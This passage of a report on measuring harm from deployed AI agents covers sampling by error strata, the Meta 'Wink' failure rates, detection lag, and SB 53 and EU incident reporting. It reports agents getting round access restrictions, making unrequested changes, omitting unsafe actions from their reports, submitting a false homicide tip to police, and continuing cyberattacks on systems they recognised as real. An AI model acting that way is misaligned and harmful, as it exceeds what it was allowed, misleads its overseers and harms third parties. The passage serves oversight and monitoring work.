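The 65% is a conditional rate, like those from the pre-release tests described earlier. Most of the agents had full access to files and commands, some of the tasks were impossible, and medium severity includes fairly mild behaviour. If one session in 20 hits an error of this kind and both measured rates hold, about 3.5% of all sessions would contain an unsafe step, and 93% of those would have hit an error. The median session would have no error and look fine.

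This suggests an easy improvement to sampling. Logs usually record errors, so an operator can treat sessions with an error as a separate stratum, review more of them and publish their harm rate separately. The operator can also check whether errors are becoming more common. If the error rate doubles, harm will nearly double too, even if the model stays the same.

Jha and colleagues also found evidence that better agents aren't automatically safer. Five of the 13 kinds of unsafe behaviour became steadily more common from GPT-4o through GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and also from the smallest version of GPT-5.4 to the largest. These included getting round access restrictions and searching far beyond the task. If the models' order were random, each behaviour would have about a one-in-72 chance of showing this pattern, so five out of 13 is unlikely to be luck. But the five probably aren't independent,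 the tests of each model were small, and all of these models came from OpenAI. They also found that giving GPT-5 more reasoning effort didn't reduce unsafe behaviour.

### How common failures hide rare ones

A company that reads its logs may still combine everything it finds into one score. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a team at Meta, shows how common everyday failures are in an in-house coding assistant used by thousands of developers. The team wrote instructions for AI classifiers and ran the classifiers on about 42,900 sessions, sampled at random from five weeks of use.

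| Misbehaviour | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| Didn't follow the user's instructions | 16.0% |
| Repeated failed tool calls | 14.0% |
| Made changes nobody had requested | 6.6% |
| Got stuck in a loop | 5.2% |
| At least one of these | 29.2% |

The four shares add up to more than 29.2% because one session can contain several problems. Most of these are plain failures, such as calling a tool with the wrong settings, but an unrequested change can be a misaligned action.

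The total is probably less sensitive to classifier errors than a rate of rare harm would be. The team set a minimum precision of 80%. If 80% of the flagged sessions contained misbehaviour and the classifiers caught 80% of all such sessions, the errors would cancel out and the true rate would still be 29.2%. If they caught only 60%, the true rate would be 39%. That error is sizeable, but far smaller than the hundredfold error that false alarms can cause when harm is rare.

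Now suppose another 0.01% of sessions contain a serious harmful action, which brings the combined rate to 29.21%. The next month, the company reduces the everyday failures by a tenth, but serious cases become ten times as common. The combined rate falls to 26.38%. In a million sessions, there are 29,200 fewer everyday failures and 900 more serious cases. If these cost $20 and $5,000 each, expected harm has risen by about $3.9 million even though the combined rate has improved.

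Even without the improvement in everyday failures, the company would probably miss the tenfold rise in serious cases. With a sample of 42,900 sessions, the margin of error on a 29% failure rate is about 0.43 percentage points, and the rise adds only 0.09 points. If the company counted serious cases separately, the expected number in the sample would rise from about four to 43, which would be obvious if reviewers labelled them reliably.

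The way a company chooses its categories can also hide serious harm. Nanda and colleagues built theirs by reading sessions that users had marked with a "Dislike" button. This is a good way to find what frustrates developers, which was the project's aim. But users can't flag an action they don't know about, and the Cornell experiments suggest that agents often leave unsafe actions out of their reports.

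The Meta data are also mixed on whether better models behave better. Claude Opus 4.5 ignored instructions less often than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 (13.2% of sessions versus 18.7%) and made fewer unrequested changes (5.2% versus 6.6%), but it got stuck in loops more often (3.6% versus 2.2%). Their rates of failed tool calls were about the same. Developers may have given the two models different tasks, which could explain some of these differences.

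### What a safety claim needs

An operator that wants to claim its fleet is safe needs several kinds of evidence, each for a different question. GovAI's recommendations, described earlier, cover some of these kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Rates by severity, with intervals | How many serious cases to expect, and how uncertain that number is | Everyday failures hide a tenfold rise in serious harm |
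| Coverage | Which sessions the rates describe | The worst sessions are in the part nobody logged |
| Recall for serious cases | How many cases the monitor probably missed | A broken monitor makes a fleet look harmless |
| Correlation between sessions | How much independent evidence there is, and how large one failure could become | One shared fault causes thousands of cases at once |
| Access held by agents | The most damage that one session could do | A rare mistake deletes an entire live system |
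| Detection lag | How long harm continues before anyone responds | Recent months look safer than they were |
| Outside checks | Whether the company's own figures are sound | Readers have to trust the company's judgement of itself |

Correlation between failures matters even when expected harm stays the same. Fleet B's average of ten severe cases a month might come from unrelated mistakes, which would cost about $20 million in a typical month. The same average might instead come from one shared fault that occurs once every ten months and causes 100 cases at once. Fleet B would then have no severe cases in most months, but would lose $200 million within days when the fault occurred. That loss could bankrupt a company able to survive losing $20 million a month.

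Evidence about access is valuable because it doesn't depend on noticing harm. If a customer-service agent can issue at most five refunds per session, each of up to $200, then refunds can't cost more than $1,000 per session, however badly the model behaves. That limit also holds for a new model, whereas a rate measured in past sessions might not. The operator also needs a limit for the whole fleet, because 10,000 sessions with the same fault could still lose $10 million in a day.

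An operator should test such limits instead of trusting the documentation. Since its misconfigured cybersecurity tests, Anthropic has asked its testing partners to verify the network settings before every evaluation and to have the model try to break out of the test environment under close human supervision. It also asks them to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment. A false claim can give a model reason to doubt that the systems it reaches are real.

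Instructing an agent not to do something is still a much weaker limit than withholding the permissions to do it, because the agent has to interpret the instructions and whoever writes them has to anticipate every case. An incident in July 2026 showed how a gap in the instructions can lead to harm.

### A false police tip and the cost of delay

Anthropic was running a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carried them out. On July 18, the agent reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, with a form for tips. It submitted a tip saying that it recalled someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the agent's instructions, which banned logging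 in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't ban submitting forms.

A task-completion measure might well have counted this run as a success, because the agent thought of a plausible task for the page and finished it.

Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The detection lag was therefore 72 days. Anthropic told the police nine days later, on October 7, and published its account two days after that. The police, who hadn't known about the tip, then found that their site had marked it as spam and hadn't forwarded it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

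Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that the cases the company had identified, including this one, had minimal real-world impact. That seems right for the false tip, but a spam filter on the police site limited the impact, not any safeguard of Anthropic's. The company has switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

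A recurring fault does more harm the longer it goes undetected. Suppose a fleet runs a million sessions a day, and a new fault affects one in 100,000. A detection lag of 72 days allows 720 harmful sessions before anyone can respond, while a lag of one day allows ten. If a fault can be fixed quickly once found, shortening the lag can prevent as much harm as making the model safer. Faster detection does little to reduce the harm from a single irreversible act, such as publishing a stolen password.

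A long lag also makes recent figures look better than they are. Suppose a fleet has exactly 20 serious incidents every month, and the operator finds a quarter of them by the end of the month and the rest gradually. At the end of June, its records would look like this:

| Month | Actual incidents | Share found by the end of June | Known incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 20 | 90% | 18 |
| March | 20 | 80% | 16 |
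| April | 20 | 70% | 14 |
| May | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| June | 20 | 25% | 5 |

Known incidents fall by 72% in four months although nothing has changed. Epidemiologists face the same problem when hospitals report cases late, and they correct for it by dividing the known cases by the share normally found by that point. For June, this gives an estimate of 5 ÷ 25% = 20 incidents. The correction is rough, because a count of five is compatible with anything from about 6 to 47 actual incidents. It also relies on how long past incidents took to find, so it can't account for incidents that nobody ever finds.

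The median detection lag can be short even when some harmful sessions go unnoticed for months. Suppose an operator discovers 90 of 100 harmful sessions within an hour and the other ten after six months. The median lag is under an hour, but those ten sessions account for more than 99% of the total time that harm went unnoticed. Operators should therefore also publish the longest lags and the share of cases that took more than, say, a month. They should report the time to detect an incident separately from the time to notify those affected, because better monitoring shortens only detection, and notification time depends mostly on how quickly a company is willing to tell people.

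### What investigators need

A transcript often shows what an agent did without showing why. Ezell and colleagues list three kinds of information that help explain an incident: activity logs, system documentation and access, and details of the tools the agent used. For the false tip, the log shows the submitted message, and the system prompt shows that the instructions didn't forbid it. Details of the browser tool would show whether the tool could have asked a person for approval first.

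Kirgis and colleagues point out that the benchmark, the scaffolding and the model provider may each add instructions, so even working out what the agent read can take effort. They recommend standard log formats, and giving independent evaluators restricted access to transcripts that can't be published because of privacy or trade secrets.

Investigators also need to be able to run the model. In July 2026, Anthropic described its cybersecurity incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that they believed they were in a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims from what the models wrote. Its researchers had restarted the models from particular points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. When the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged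 possible harm more often but acted much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, was much less likely to continue when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Rerunning a model can also reveal that a good outcome was luck. An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that its target was real, but in most of the reruns it carried on attacking. Someone with only the original transcript might have concluded that the model could be trusted to stop. A transcript records only one of the many things a model might have done, so investigators need to rerun the exact version that was running at the time, even if the company has since retired it.

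Outside investigators' access has so far depended on agreements with the companies. METR spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, and its review covered events from June 26 to July 13. That period began more than six weeks after an agent left the first note for others. METR stated that, except where its account noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. This assurance is useful, but OpenAI still controlled what readers could see.

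Anthropic's agreement with METR is much broader. It runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic employees may share confidential information with the investigators. Anthropic also published the full transcript of the most serious incident, so people without an agreement can check its analysis. Anthropic found the fourth incident while preparing transcripts for METR, which shows that an outside check can be useful before the investigators start.

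### Reporting duties in California and the EU

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has made some incident reports compulsory since January 1, 2026. Developers of the most computationally demanding models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow and mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, along with models that deceive their developers to escape controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

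Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. The European Commission gained the power to enforce this in August 2026. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Companies that have signed the accompanying voluntary code have two to 15 days to send a first report, depending on the type of incident.

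The false murder tip probably didn't meet either definition, and neither would most of the harmful sessions discussed here. The fixed deadlines also start when a company learns of an incident, so a company that takes seven months to notice a serious case can still report it on time. Neither law requires companies to publish harm rates, coverage or recall, and a company with poor monitoring will tend to have fewer incidents to report.
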